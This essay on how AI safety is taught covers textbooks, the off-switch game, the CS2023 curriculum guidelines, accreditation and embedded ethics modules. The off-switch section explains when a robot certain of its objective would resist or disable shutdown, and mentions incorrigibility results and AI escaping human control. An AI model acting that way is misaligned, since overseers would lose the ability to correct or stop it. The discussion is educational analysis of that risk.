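Russell and Norvig published the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* in April 2020. In the preface they explain that they used to define the goal of AI as building systems that maximise an objective supplied by their designers. They no longer assume that the system knows the objective. It may have to learn what people want, and must behave acceptably while still unsure.

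The opening chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook calls the old approach the "standard model" and criticizes it because people can rarely state an objective completely and correctly. Their example is a self-driving car that is meant to reach its destination safely. Every journey carries some risk of injury, so a car that put safety strictly first would stay in the garage. Someone has to decide how much risk a faster journey is worth and how much the car may annoy other drivers, and few passengers could write those trade-offs down. Students therefore meet one of the five questions from the first section, whether a system's objective is fully specified, in the first week of an AI course.

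### What the later chapters still teach

Most of the technical chapters in the fourth edition still teach methods for a fixed objective. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell names two of the main ones, search and reinforcement learning, as instances of the standard model. A search program receives a cost for each action and a test for the goal, and finds the sequence of actions that reaches the goal at the lowest total cost. A reinforcement learning program receives a numerical reward for its actions and learns the behaviour that brings the most reward over time.

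The fourth edition has about 70 pages on sequential decisions and reinforcement learning. It has about four on unknown preferences and three on inverse reinforcement learning, a way to infer a person's goals from their behavior. A chapter on decisions involving several agents also covers assistance games, in which a robot helps a person whose goals it does not fully know.

One reason for this balance is that a student who cannot yet solve a problem with a known reward will struggle with one in which the reward is uncertain. The newer methods also use the older mathematics. Russell treats the standard model as a special case, which applies when people can state the whole objective, as they can for a puzzle. He also writes that the new approach has too many open problems to list. It does not yet offer students tested algorithms like those for search.

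Students can easily miss that uncertainty about the objective should change a machine's behaviour only if the machine can learn more while it works. If a robot thinks a plan is equally likely to be worth −40 or +60 to its owner, and it can learn nothing more, it may as well treat the plan as worth the average, 10, and the standard model works as before. Russell's argument depends on the robot being able to learn more, because then it can gain by asking or waiting, and by treating an objection as evidence that it has misjudged what the owner wants.

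Russell blames the standard model for harm from social media. He argues that algorithms that choose posts to maximise clicks will learn to make users more predictable, and that this may add to political extremism. The logic is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. During the 2020 US election campaign, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months and found no significant change in political polarisation. The result does not rule out slower effects, but teachers should not present the example as settled.

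The fourth edition came out before chatbots became common. Chatbot developers learn part of the objective from people, by asking raters which of two answers is better and training a second model to predict the ratings. They then often train the chatbot to earn high scores from that model, which fixes the objective again for that stage. A student who knows only the standard model could build such a system competently without asking what the raters had overlooked.

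### Bridges and known loads

In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), Russell proposed redefining the field of AI so that researchers aim for intelligence that is provably aligned with human values instead of pure intelligence. He compared this to nuclear fusion, where researchers treat containing the reaction as part of the job. According to Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he drafted an open letter two months later asking researchers to look beyond making AI more powerful, and thousands of people signed it.

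He has also compared AI with civil engineering, where keeping a bridge up is part of building it, and an engineer whose bridge collapses has failed at the job. By the same reasoning, a student who builds an agent that nobody can correct has failed at AI, however well the agent performs, and a course shouldn't leave safety to an optional last week.

One objection is that bridge engineers can look up how heavy lorries are and how strong steel is, then add a safety margin, but no table lists everything people will ask a chatbot to do. A margin also does not make up for a missing requirement, as with the dosing program that ignored kidney function. Russell himself expects a capable machine with a fixed objective to guard against anyone who might interfere, which a bridge cannot do.

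Engineers have not always known the loads their bridges would face, though. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State twisted apart in a moderate wind in 1940, four months after it opened, because its designers had considered the steady push of the wind but not the oscillations it could cause. London's Millennium Bridge began to sway on its opening day in 2000 as pedestrians unconsciously adjusted their steps to its movement. It closed within days, and engineers fitted dampers. Civil engineers responded to such surprises by changing how they designed and tested bridges, rather than handing the problem to a separate group of colleagues.

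The comparison therefore supports Russell's claim about who should be responsible for safety, but gives less support to any suggestion that AI engineers already have equivalent methods. Russell seems to recognise that good components are not enough. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) calls for a theory of how AI systems fit into society, similar to what city planning provides for buildings and bridges. Russell judges a system by what happens after people start using it, much as Leveson judged the Therac-25 by its whole design and not only its software.

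### The off-switch example

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small mathematical model to study when a robot would let a person turn it off. Russell co-wrote the paper, and the fourth edition of his textbook includes the game, which is simple enough for students to work through in a few minutes.

The robot has a plan, such as booking a hotel. Its objective is the best result for its owner, but it is uncertain how much she would like the plan. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

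Russell's popular book *Human Compatible* (2019) gives a numerical example in which a robot's estimate of a plan's value to its owner ranges from −40 to +60, with every value equally likely.

- If the robot acts at once, the average value is (−40 + 60) ÷ 2 = 10.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it waits, there is a 60% chance that she likes the plan, which is then worth 30 on average. Otherwise she switches the robot off and gets 0. The average is 0.6 × 30 = 18.

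Even though the robot already expected her to like the plan, it gains 8 by waiting because her decision removes the bad outcomes.

Now suppose she sometimes makes mistakes, choosing wrongly with probability e regardless of the stakes. If she always chooses correctly, waiting is worth 18 on average. If she always chooses wrongly, she blocks the good plans and allows the bad ones, which come up 40% of the time and have an average value of −20, so waiting is worth −8. The value of waiting is therefore 18(1 − e) − 8e, or 18 − 26e. This falls to 10, the value of acting at once, when e is 8/26, or about 31%.

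The kind of mistake matters as well as the number:

| How the person decides | Average value of waiting |
|---|---|
| Always correctly | 18 |
| Wrongly one time in ten, at random | 15.4 |
| Approves every good plan but stops only one bad plan in ten | 10.8 |
| Approves everything | 10 |
| Tosses a coin | 5 |

The third row resembles an overworked pharmacist who accepts nearly every order from a hospital's ordering agent. The pharmacist's review still has a little value, but if each review took up staff time worth 1, the agent would do better by not asking.

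Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model errors more realistically, with people rarely getting important decisions wrong but often getting trivial ones wrong. For instance, the owner might approve a plan worth −40 less than 2% of the time but one worth −5 about 38% of the time. If her errors follow the same curve throughout, she errs in about 14% of cases and waiting is worth about 16.5. If she erred at the same rate but at random, waiting would be worth about 14.4.

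The robot's confidence also matters. If it estimates that the plan is worth between −5 and +25, acting at once is still worth 10, but waiting is better only if the owner errs less than about 4% of the time. If the robot is certain of the value, waiting can never beat its own best choice, and is worse if the owner might be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that a robot certain of its objective has no reason to keep its off switch unless the person always chooses correctly.

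This shows students that two robots with the same skills can treat being switched off differently, one as an obstacle to its goal and the other as information about what the goal is. Engineers must protect the first robot's off switch, for example with circuits the robot cannot reach. For the second robot, they still need to know how good the human's decisions will be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

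Hadfield-Menell and colleagues added a designer who sets the robot's level of uncertainty, and found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. More uncertainty than that made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this result as a fine balance between a robot too certain to accept correction and one too uncertain to help. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) covers a later version in which the person first signals what she wants. It includes a proof that, if she is not fully rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it has some uncertainty.

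The game leaves out much of what makes real systems hard to control. It involves only one decision, and the owner's choice is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, study the question, and then decide for itself. Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that the incentive to obey a shutdown command can also disappear if programmers make mistakes in the set of objectives the robot considers possible.

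The game also assumes that designers can make a robot care about what its owner wants and give it the right amount of doubt about what that is. People who train large neural networks cannot directly set either. A student who works through the example can explain why a certain kind of agent would resist correction, but could not guarantee that a particular chatbot is a safer kind.

### Other machine learning textbooks

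Many students learn machine learning from books that do not cover AI as a whole. *Deep Learning* (2016), by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, has no chapter on safety or ethics. It covers adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail, but mostly as a way to improve training, and it leaves their security implications outside the chapter's scope.

Their chapter on practical methods comes closer to a safety judgment. They tell readers to choose a measure of performance first and to work out what error rate the application needs to be safe or useful. One example is a Google project to read house numbers from street photographs. The team wanted to match human accuracy, about 98%, and chose to design a system that could decline to answer when unsure, provided it still handled 95% of the images.

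Christopher and Hugh Bishop's *Deep Learning: Foundations and Concepts* (2024) has no separate safety chapter either, but it teaches a similar idea through decision theory. A screening program can assign a higher loss to missing a cancer than to raising a false alarm. If a missed cancer has a loss of 100 and a false alarm has a loss of 1, the program should flag a patient with a 2% chance of cancer, because the expected loss is 2 for sending the patient home and 0.98 for flagging. The program can also pass doubtful cases to a doctor. This method handles unequal harms well once somebody has supplied the losses. Students get less practice in choosing those values or in asking whether the doctor will have time to review the cases.

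Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, two founders of the field, state the standard model most openly in *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (second edition, 2018). Their "reward hypothesis" is that people can think of every goal as maximising the total of a single number received over time. They warn that the number has to reflect the real goal, since a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them and lose the game. Their last chapter discusses how to design rewards and how agents can find unexpected ways to earn them. It ends with the risks of AI and a call for researchers to adapt the methods of control engineering to make learning agents acceptably safe in the physical world. Readers reach this chapter only after some 400 pages of methods that take the reward as given.

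Simon Prince covers the subject at greater length in *Understanding Deep Learning* (2023). He introduces ethics in the first chapter, and in the last he and the philosopher Travis LaCroix cover value alignment, bias, explainability and misuse. They also discuss whether scientists can keep values out of their work, and why a researcher may find it hard to act responsibly when competitors do not. The chapter gives students reasons to question a project, but it contains much less on finding and controlling hazards than a safety engineer would expect. It is also easy to skip because it comes last.

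A student who uses only these books can learn to choose an error rate without learning how to show that a whole system is acceptably safe. The books have different purposes, and it would be unfair to expect a book about neural networks to include a full course in hazard analysis.

### Books about AI safety

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) for readers from any discipline, and it is free online. He begins with four ways AI could lead to catastrophe: people misuse it deliberately, competition pushes developers to cut corners, organisations have accidents, or AI systems escape human control. Later chapters cover the safety of individual systems, safety engineering, complex systems, ethics, collective action and governance.

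The AI textbook's chapter on safety engineering covers much of what the Therac-25 case teaches. Hendrycks separates a hazard from people's exposure and vulnerability to it, so students can see several ways to reduce a risk. A developer might remove a dangerous ability from a model, restrict who can use the model, or help likely victims protect themselves. He explains why layers of defence help only if they do not share the same weaknesses, and covers Leveson's view that accidents are failures of control. He also warns that rare events can be far larger than anything in past data, so a developer who has seen a thousand small failures may have learned little about the largest possible one.

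Hendrycks's choice of subjects addresses part of Roel Dobbe's complaint that AI safety researchers neglect the institutions around a model. It is unlikely to satisfy Kroll and colleagues, who object to studying hypothetical future systems, because the book opens with catastrophes that have not happened. Hendrycks would presumably reply that engineers cannot wait for a first catastrophe to learn from. The book also ranges from neural networks to theories of wellbeing and international conflict, so a teacher who wants students to analyse one real design in depth would probably have to add a project.

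Markov Grey and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie lead the *AI Safety Atlas*, an online textbook from the French Center for AI Safety. It covers what AI can do, its risks, ways to reduce them, and governance. The more technical chapters cover evaluation, objectives that fail to capture what designers want, and wrong goals that a model learns in training. They then cover how people might supervise systems that outperform them, and interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a model.

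The Atlas distinguishes two failures that the standard model can make hard to tell apart. Designers may reward the wrong thing, or they may reward the right thing while the system learns something else. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran to the right-hand end anyway, even though the reward had been correct throughout. Students who learn only to write better objectives would not know how to fix this, and might not think to test for it by moving the coin.

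The Atlas is an online book that can be revised as the field changes, which is useful because last year's examples may already be out of date. But methods such as interpretability are still research, and an engineer can't learn from a list of promising techniques whether any of them is good enough for a hospital. The Atlas also has less about established safety engineering than Hendrycks does.

Teachers use both books mainly in dedicated safety courses and reading groups, whose students have usually chosen the subject. The fourth edition of Russell and Norvig has far fewer pages on safety but reaches many students who would never have signed up for such a course.

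### Unsafe functions in systems textbooks

Research on security teaching provides a parallel. *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (Wen, Chinn and Bai, 2026) summarises two studies of university computer systems courses by Majed Almansoori and colleagues. One found that students often use unsafe functions, and the other found that the course textbooks rarely warn about these functions.

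An unsafe function works correctly on the inputs in a typical exercise. The C function `strcpy`, for example, copies text from one place in memory to another without checking whether it fits. If a program reserves 16 bytes for a name and a user enters 40 letters, `strcpy` overwrites whatever is stored next. An attacker can sometimes use this to take control of the program. A student who tests the program with "Alice" sees nothing wrong, and gets full marks if the marker runs the same test.

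An AI exercise can hide an unsafe design in the same way, by giving no warning about a component that seems to work. The agent earns a high score in the supplied environment, and nobody asks what it would do if the score left something out.

The two findings do not prove that the textbooks caused the unsafe code. Wen and colleagues also cite research showing that students tend to trust code written by other people, so many may have copied the functions from classmates or the web. Lecturers also use these functions, and old code contains many of them. Wen and colleagues cite other research that found signs of a security mindset among undergraduates who had taken no security course, so textbooks are not the only source of good habits either.

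Yasemin Acar and colleagues came closer to testing cause and effect in *You Get Where You're Looking For* (2016). They asked 54 Android developers, some of them students, to write code involving security and privacy. Some could use only the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, some only the official documentation and some only books, while the rest could use any source. Developers restricted to Stack Overflow wrote significantly less secure code than those restricted to the documentation or books. But those using the documentation produced less working code than those using Stack Overflow, so a programmer facing a deadline has a reason to choose the less secure source.

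The experiment shows that reference material can change the code developers write while consulting it. It doesn't show whether the effect lasts for years, or whether reading about objectives changes decisions about what to build. No published study appears to have followed graduates who used different AI textbooks and compared the systems they later built. Researchers could have compared students who used the third edition of Russell and Norvig with those who used the fourth, though other parts of AI courses changed at the same time. In a better test, researchers would assign different readings to different sections of one course and, a year or more later, ask the students to review a design whose objective leaves out something important.

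## How curriculum guidelines and accreditation decide what is required

A teacher who runs short of time can skip the last chapter of a textbook more easily than a topic the degree requires. In the United States each university sets its own requirements, but professional societies and accreditors influence them. The societies publish guidelines on what every computer science graduate should know, and the accreditors check whole degree programmes against written criteria. The current guidelines include more about the ethics of AI than the previous ones did, but most of what safety engineers teach is still either optional or missing.

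### Who writes the guidelines

The ACM, a large international computing society, published its first model curriculum in 1968 and has helped to replace it about once a decade. The current edition is *Computer Science Curricula 2023* (CS2023), by Kumar, Raj and colleagues (2024). Its sponsors are the ACM, the IEEE Computer Society and, for the first time, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a society of AI researchers.

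The task force had 94 members from 17 countries and worked for three years, with a separate committee for each of 17 "knowledge areas". It first surveyed 427 educators and 865 people in industry. Later it asked 182 educators, for each topic in the proposed core, whether every graduate must know it. Such a poll is a sensible way to find topics that most departments can teach, but it is worse at finding topics they should teach and don't, because lecturers are unlikely to vote to require a method they have never used, such as fault trees.

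Some areas of the guidelines received little outside review. The AI committee sent 11 invitations to review its first two drafts and received two formal reviews, though it later collected comments from AAAI members by email. A few people with strong opinions could therefore have a real effect on what the guidelines require.

### Core topics, and why there are so few

Every student should study the topics in the CS Core. The KA (knowledge area) Core is for students who go deeper into one area, such as AI or security, and each department chooses which areas to cover in depth. All other topics are electives. Kumar and colleagues put the CS Core at 270 classroom hours, or nearly seven 40-hour courses.

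The core had grown from 280 hours in 2001 to 290 in 2008 and 308 in 2013, which was a problem for departments that wanted or needed a small degree. Kumar and colleagues reduced it to leave room for specialisation. They say that if a department leaves out an optional topic, readers should see "a choice of focus, not lack of value".

The actual reduction was only about nine hours. The 2013 guidelines required departments to teach all 165 hours of Tier 1 but only 80% of the 143 hours in Tier 2, so the minimum was about 279 hours.

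| Knowledge area | 2013, Tier 1 | 2013, Tier 2 | CS2023, CS Core | CS2023, KA Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 0 | 10 | 12 (16 with shared hours) | 18 |
| Software engineering | 6 | 22 | 6 | 21 |
| Security | 3 | 6 | 6 | 35 |
| Society, Ethics, and the Profession | 11 | 5 | 18 | 14 |
| All areas | 165 | 143 | 270 | Varies by degree |

In the 2013 guidelines, AI had no hours in Tier 1 and ten in Tier 2. A department could drop up to 28 hours of Tier 2, so a student could graduate from a compliant programme without studying any AI.

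CS2023 requires every computer science student to study 16 hours of AI. Its table of totals shows 12 because the task force counts three hours on search under algorithms and one on probability under mathematics. Three of the 16 hours, or about 1% of all core hours, cover the applications of AI and its impact on society.

The separate area called Society, Ethics, and the Profession has 18 hours in the CS Core, about 7% of the total, and 14 in the KA Core. Those hours have to cover topics as varied as privacy, intellectual property, sustainability, communication and the history of computing. Software engineering shares six of the 18 hours, for teamwork and product requirements, and security shares four. Most other knowledge areas list their own ethical topics but assign no hours to them. Kumar and colleagues say this is meant to let departments decide where to teach the material.

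Students are most likely to hear about hazard analysis in software engineering. That subject had 28 core hours across two tiers in the 2013 curriculum guidelines, and now has six that everyone must take. The software engineering committee preferred material that graduates would need immediately to material that would matter later in their careers. New graduates seldom have the authority to reject a design, so by that standard they can learn hazard analysis later.

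### The required AI topics and the five questions

Eaton, Dodds, Epstein and colleagues (2024) wrote the AI chapter of the guidelines, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The table compares the chapter's required topics with the five questions from the first section.

| Question about a kind of system | Nearest topics that every student should study |
|---|---|
| How bad is failure? | The implications of one application for society; bias in data, algorithms and evaluation |
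| How much can it do without approval? | Autonomous, semi-autonomous and mixed-initiative agents; human autonomy and oversight |
| Is its objective fully specified? | Agents that pursue goals or maximise utility; underspecified problems |
| Can people check its behaviour before use? | Testing on data kept out of training; the pitfalls of a model; trust and explainability |
| Can people stop it and undo its effects? | Human oversight, in general terms |

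A student who learned everything on this list could describe a hospital's drug-ordering agent as autonomous, test whether it works equally well for Black and white patients, and explain why someone should oversee it. But nothing on the list would prompt the student to ask how many people the agent could kill, or to notice that staff cannot take back a drug once a patient has swallowed it.

The topic of underspecified problems comes closest to Russell's criticism of the standard model. Although Russell's co-author Peter Norvig was on the committee, the required topics do not include the idea that a machine might be uncertain about its objective. Inverse reinforcement learning appears only as an elective.

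Under the curriculum guidelines, students should be able to "analyze" the impact of an AI application on society, but only to "describe" some of the ways that generative models fail. Describing is at the lowest level of the guidelines' scale of skills, while analysing is at a higher level, along with choosing, criticising and recommending. Judging whether to build a system would also belong at that higher level.

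The AI chapter has no topic on safety, alignment or hazard analysis, even among its electives. The closest are the robotics electives, which cover liability, autonomous weapons and human control. Eaton and colleagues also suggest course schedules, which allot four of 38 hours to applications and society in general AI and three of 42 in robotics, even though robots can physically injure people.

Some of the missing material is in other chapters, such as the one on software engineering. There, every student should learn the difference between verification ("Are we building the thing right?") and validation ("Did we build the right thing?"). This is close to the difference between reliability and safety, because a dosing program that ignores kidney function could pass verification and fail validation. The KA Core includes identifying and managing a product's risks, the special problems of testing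 safety-critical software, and the difficulty of achieving very high reliability. Fault tolerance and formal methods, including formal verification, are elective. The chapter does not list hazard analysis or safety cases.

Students get the most practice at something like hazard analysis when they study security. Under the guidelines, every student should learn to build a threat model, which lists the ways an attacker could harm a system, and to weigh the cost of a protection against the risk. The security chapter also mentions accidents, since one required topic is building systems that stay dependable despite "errors, accidents, or malicious adversaries". Students could use the same method to analyze a tired nurse's mistakes, but the teacher would have to point this out.

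Only one of the 162 units in the guidelines has "safety" in its title, an operating systems unit called "Protection and Safety" whose topics include attacks. The word also appears in material on programming languages that prevent certain errors and in advice about falls while wearing a virtual reality headset.

### What the AI committee accepted and refused

The committee published logs of the main comments on its drafts, along with its replies. The logs show that ethics was easy to add when it took no time away from anything else.

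One reviewer complained that none of the 16 learning outcomes for machine learning mentioned ethics. According to ACM's *Gamma Version Revision Report*, which covers comments from October 2023, the committee agreed and added one that did. It also added ethical topics to the electives on agents and robotics, and explainability to the Knowledge Area (KA) Core. None of these changes needed extra hours.

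Another reviewer wanted more emphasis on ethics generally, and the committee increased the time for applications and societal impact from two hours to three in both the CS Core and the KA Core. The extra hour was also meant to satisfy someone else's request for more on how generative models work, so ethics gains 30 minutes if a teacher divides the hour evenly.

Technical topics had determined supporters too. One argued for constraint satisfaction, a method for problems such as timetabling, by counting paper titles in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. There were 53 with "constraint satisfaction" and one with "beam search", which was already in the KA Core. The committee moved constraint satisfaction into the KA Core and increased search there from four hours to six.

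ACM's *Version Beta Revision Report*, the log for the previous draft, records requests for separate units on ethical AI, including one that would have taken hours from search. The committee replied that search needed its hours and that ethics already had a place alongside applications. The chapter supports teaching the two together on the grounds that students benefit from studying ethics next to the methods it concerns. The next section considers whether this works better than a separate course.

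Other reviewers wanted the opposite. One called the draft archaic and said that students who followed it could not get a job in AI because it had too little deep learning. Neither log records a request for safety engineering or alignment. The logs cover only the main comments, but the committee is very unlikely to have rejected many detailed proposals on the subject.

### Is danger part of the problem or part of the application?

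A reviewer asked the committee to add ethical issues to an introductory exercise in which students list the characteristics of an AI problem. The committee declined because the same abstract problem could occur in a video game or in real life, with very different ethical implications. It said that ethics was tied to the application, so students should study it there.

The hospital's ordering agent is a good test of this argument. The guidelines classify problems by five characteristics:

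- whether the program can observe everything relevant
- whether other agents are involved
- whether chance affects the results
- whether the situation changes while the program is deciding
- whether quantities vary continuously or in steps

The agent cannot see how well a patient's kidneys are working between blood tests. Nurses and pharmacists act alongside it, patients respond unpredictably, and their condition can change from hour to hour. If a programmer put the same agent into a video game about running a hospital, all five answers could stay the same, but a failure could not kill anyone. The committee is right that students cannot tell from the abstract problem how bad a failure would be.

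But students can find other dangers in the game. If the agent earns points for short stays, it may discharge simulated patients who are about to relapse, as the real one might. The fault is in the reward, so a student could find it without visiting a hospital. The game can also model actions that can't be undone, such as giving a dose. Students could therefore also classify problems by whether actions are reversible, and by whether the objective is what people want or only a proxy for it. Both characteristics are as abstract as the existing five, and a teacher could explain them in a few minutes. The committee's argument is a good answer to the reviewer who asked for ethics, but it would not be a good reason to reject these two characteristics.

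A reviewer of an earlier draft of CS2023 suggested listing the main ethical issues for each field, such as medicine or social media. The committee declined because it wanted to give teachers as much flexibility as possible, and said that teachers were responsible for identifying the issues. CS2023 requires at least one application, so what students discuss depends heavily on which one the teacher picks. A class that studies film recommendations may never discuss physical injury.

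### What accreditors check

Accreditation approves a degree programme, unlike licensing, which permits a person to practise. ABET, a US-based non-profit, accredits computing and engineering programmes in many countries. A department describes its programme in a written self-study, a visiting team inspects the programme, and the process repeats at least every six years.

ABET's computing criteria are much shorter than CS2023. Graduates must be able to recognise their professional responsibilities and make informed judgments based on legal and ethical principles. The curriculum must include secure computing and the effects of computing on individuals, organisations and society. ABET does not specify hours for any of these. In Britain the BCS, the professional body for IT, also expects the degrees it accredits to cover legal, social, ethical and professional issues.

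ABET's criteria for computing and engineering differ on safety. Computing students must be able to design a solution that meets a given set of computing requirements, while engineering students must be able to design one that meets specified needs with consideration of public health, safety and welfare. The dosing program that ignores kidney function could pass as good work under the computing criterion, because it meets the requirements its programmers were given. Under the engineering criterion, a student would also have to consider its effect on patients.

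ABET accredits software engineering degrees under the engineering criteria, so a university has to show that it teaches software engineering students to consider public safety. It doesn't have to show this for computer science students, even though they might take many of the same classes. Neither criterion requires a course in hazard analysis, and an engineering department might satisfy the wording with a paragraph in a project report.

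Accreditation in computing is also voluntary. Stanford's computer science degree does not have it, and its graduates have no trouble finding work.

For the 2024–25 academic year, ABET had specific criteria for degrees in computer science, cybersecurity, data science, information systems and information technology, but not for degrees in AI. A university could still seek accreditation for an AI degree under the general computing criteria, which cover ethics and security briefly. ABET revises its criteria every year, so universities planning an AI degree need to check the latest edition.

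### What AI degrees require

The number of AI degrees is growing quickly. For *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S.*, Muzny, Ithier and colleagues (2026) searched the websites of 569 American institutions that produce 86% of the country's computer science graduates. By April 2026 they had found 89 AI minors and 73 AI majors, up from 62 majors at the end of January. They used a language model to find and label the programmes, then checked the labels by hand.

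They could analyse the requirements of 66 majors and 87 minors:

| Required course | AI majors | AI minors |
|---|---|---|
| General AI | 92% | 78% |
| Ethics of AI | 38% | 24% |

Of the 66 majors, 77% also require machine learning, including every major without a general AI course, and 46 require both subjects. But 41 have no required course in AI ethics. Ethics is still about as common a requirement as deep learning and natural language processing, two of the field's main technical subjects. Only slightly more than a third of the majors require each of those. A 40-hour ethics course is also about 13 times as long as the three hours in CS2023.

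The figures could understate how much ethics students learn, because a major that teaches ethics inside its technical courses counts as having no ethics course. They could also overstate how much students learn about safety, because a course on AI ethics might be entirely about bias and copyright and not include hazards or human control. Muzny and colleagues sorted AI courses under 13 labels, none of which was safety, so a required safety course would probably have gone under responsible AI or miscellaneous.

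The degrees also vary in how much AI they require. Muzny and colleagues found a range of 3 to 42 required credits, after adjusting for the length of the degree. An employer therefore cannot assume much about what someone with an AI degree has studied, and certainly not that they have ever analysed a hazard.

### Should degrees require safety hours?

If the next guidelines required four hours on safety, a teacher could use one to explain why a reliable system can be dangerous and one to cover severity, risk and ways to control a hazard. In the other two, students could analyse a system that contains an AI model and recommend whether to build it, and it would be important to let them recommend against it.

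The most common objection to any new requirement is that degrees are already full, but how much room they have depends on their size. Kumar and colleagues offer plans for degrees with eight to 16 computing courses. Eight courses of 40 hours make 320 hours, which leaves 50 if the whole 270-hour core has to fit into them. Four hours of safety would take up 8% of those 50 hours, compared with about 1% of the 370 hours left in a degree with 16 courses.

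The existing core may have room for hazard analysis. The software engineering table in CS2023 lists three required hours for product requirements, shared with Society, Ethics, and the Profession, but the unit on product requirements has no CS Core topics. Deciding what a system must never do is part of working out its requirements, so a department could teach hazard analysis in those hours and still follow the guidelines.

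Finding people to teach it is a more serious problem. Kumar and colleagues report that rising enrolment has strained teaching staff and that departments struggle to recruit lecturers. A lecturer with no background in safety can run a good class on the Therac-25 from published materials. Marking a hazard analysis is harder, because the most important mistake is a hazard the student left out, and a lecturer who has not thought of it either will not notice the omission.

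The treatment of security in CS2023 suggests that AI safety could also spread through the degree. CS2023 gives security six hours of its own and relies on other areas for about 28 more, so lecturers in databases and operating systems each teach a little. Even the first programming course is supposed to develop a "security mindset". But security had help that AI safety lacks. In the United States, the National Security Agency recognises universities whose cybersecurity programmes meet its requirements, and a federal agency maintains a list of the skills that cybersecurity jobs need. This fits the view that education follows incentives, although the security committee also had its own reasons, such as the number of attacks on essential services.

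Another objection, that AI changes too fast for a document that lasts ten years, is a good reason not to require particular alignment techniques, which may be obsolete before the students graduate. Eaton and colleagues acknowledge how fast the field changes and tell teachers to keep up with it themselves. One of their examples of a chatbot is Bard, which Google renamed Gemini in February 2024, before the task force had finished copy-editing. The guidelines should still cover hazards, severity and independent safeguards, because those ideas were already old when the Therac-25 injured its first patient in 1985 and they apply just as well to an AI agent.

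The last objection is that a requirement would limit departments' freedom. Holland-Minkley and colleagues argued in 2025, from the perspective of liberal arts colleges, that no model curriculum can suit every kind of degree. They proposed a process for each department to adapt the guidelines to its own mission. A college that trains game developers might reasonably want to spend its hours on graphics, but a graduate may be writing hospital software five years later. The committee's point about video games therefore supports a requirement. If the danger depends on the application, and students don't know which applications they will work on, all of them need to know how to assess a new one. A requirement could set that as the goal and let each department choose the examples.

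At best, four hours would teach graduates to recognise when a project needs a safety engineer, and some of the questions to ask before one arrives. Departments might also treat the four hours as sufficient and drop a longer optional course.

The effect of changing the guidelines is uncertain. Muzny and colleagues found no documentation of any university applying the guidelines to its whole curriculum. They cite a 2026 comparison by Xia, Li and Cheng, which found that existing AI courses match CS2023 well but relied on word counts and similar course names. A match could also mean that the guidelines describe what departments were already teaching, which is likely when core topics are chosen by polling lecturers.

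Accreditors have more power than curriculum guidelines over the departments they accredit, because those departments must produce evidence that they meet the criteria. If ABET copied the phrase about public health, safety and welfare from its engineering criteria into its computing criteria, every computer science department it accredits would have to show that its students consider safety when they design something. Departments without ABET accreditation, such as Stanford's, could ignore the change.

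## Ethics teaching inside technical courses, and what it changes

The CS2023 guidelines let each department decide where to teach ethics, and departments have been trying different approaches for years. These efforts are the largest earlier attempt to change what computing students think is part of their job, so they give some idea of what a similar effort on safety could achieve. Students usually like the teaching and say it makes them more confident. There is much less evidence that they reason better afterwards, and hardly any about the systems they go on to build.

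### Separate courses and embedded modules

A separate ethics course that meets twice a week for 13 weeks gives students 26 sessions to read and argue, while a module inside a technical course usually gives them one or two. But separate courses are typically electives that most students never take, as Jayapal, Hammerman and Chaspari (2025) note in *Expanding AI Ethics in Higher Education Technical Curricula*. Even when the course is required, students can come away thinking that ethics is something to consider after the real work.

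Embedded ethics puts short modules into technical courses, so students might discuss privacy in the same week that they learn to store personal records. A student who takes ten such courses gets 10 to 20 sessions, though each teacher has little time to build on what the last one taught. Modules are easier to fit into a full degree because they do not replace any course, according to *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022), a study at Northeastern University. They do take an hour or two from each host lecturer.

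Separate courses are still common. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Stavrakakis and colleagues in which 38% of institutions taught computing ethics in separate courses. Nobody yet knows which format works better, because researchers have mostly compared students before and after a module, or students with and without one.

### How Harvard builds a module

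Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme has influenced many of the others. *Embedded EthiCS* (Grosz, Grant and colleagues, 2018) describes its pilot, which ran in 14 courses over three semesters from spring 2017. The programme grew out of two electives that combined computing with ethics, each of which attracted 140 to 150 applicants for 24 to 36 places. The lecturers noticed that even students who cared about ethics forgot it as soon as they had a technical problem to solve. They decided that students needed to practise ethical reasoning in their technical courses until it became a habit.

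An advanced PhD student or postdoctoral researcher in philosophy writes each module with the computer scientist who teaches the course. They look for a topic already in the course that raises an ethical problem. They preferably do this before the semester starts, so that the philosopher has time to learn the technical material. The philosopher then leads one or two class sessions, introducing a few philosophical ideas that students apply to a real case in short exercises and discussions.

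Students also do an assignment, often a short essay or a design with a written defence. The philosopher, the course's usual teaching assistants or other students mark it. Grosz and colleagues want the assignment to count towards the final grade, even if only slightly, and the computer science lecturer to attend the session. Otherwise students may treat the module as optional.

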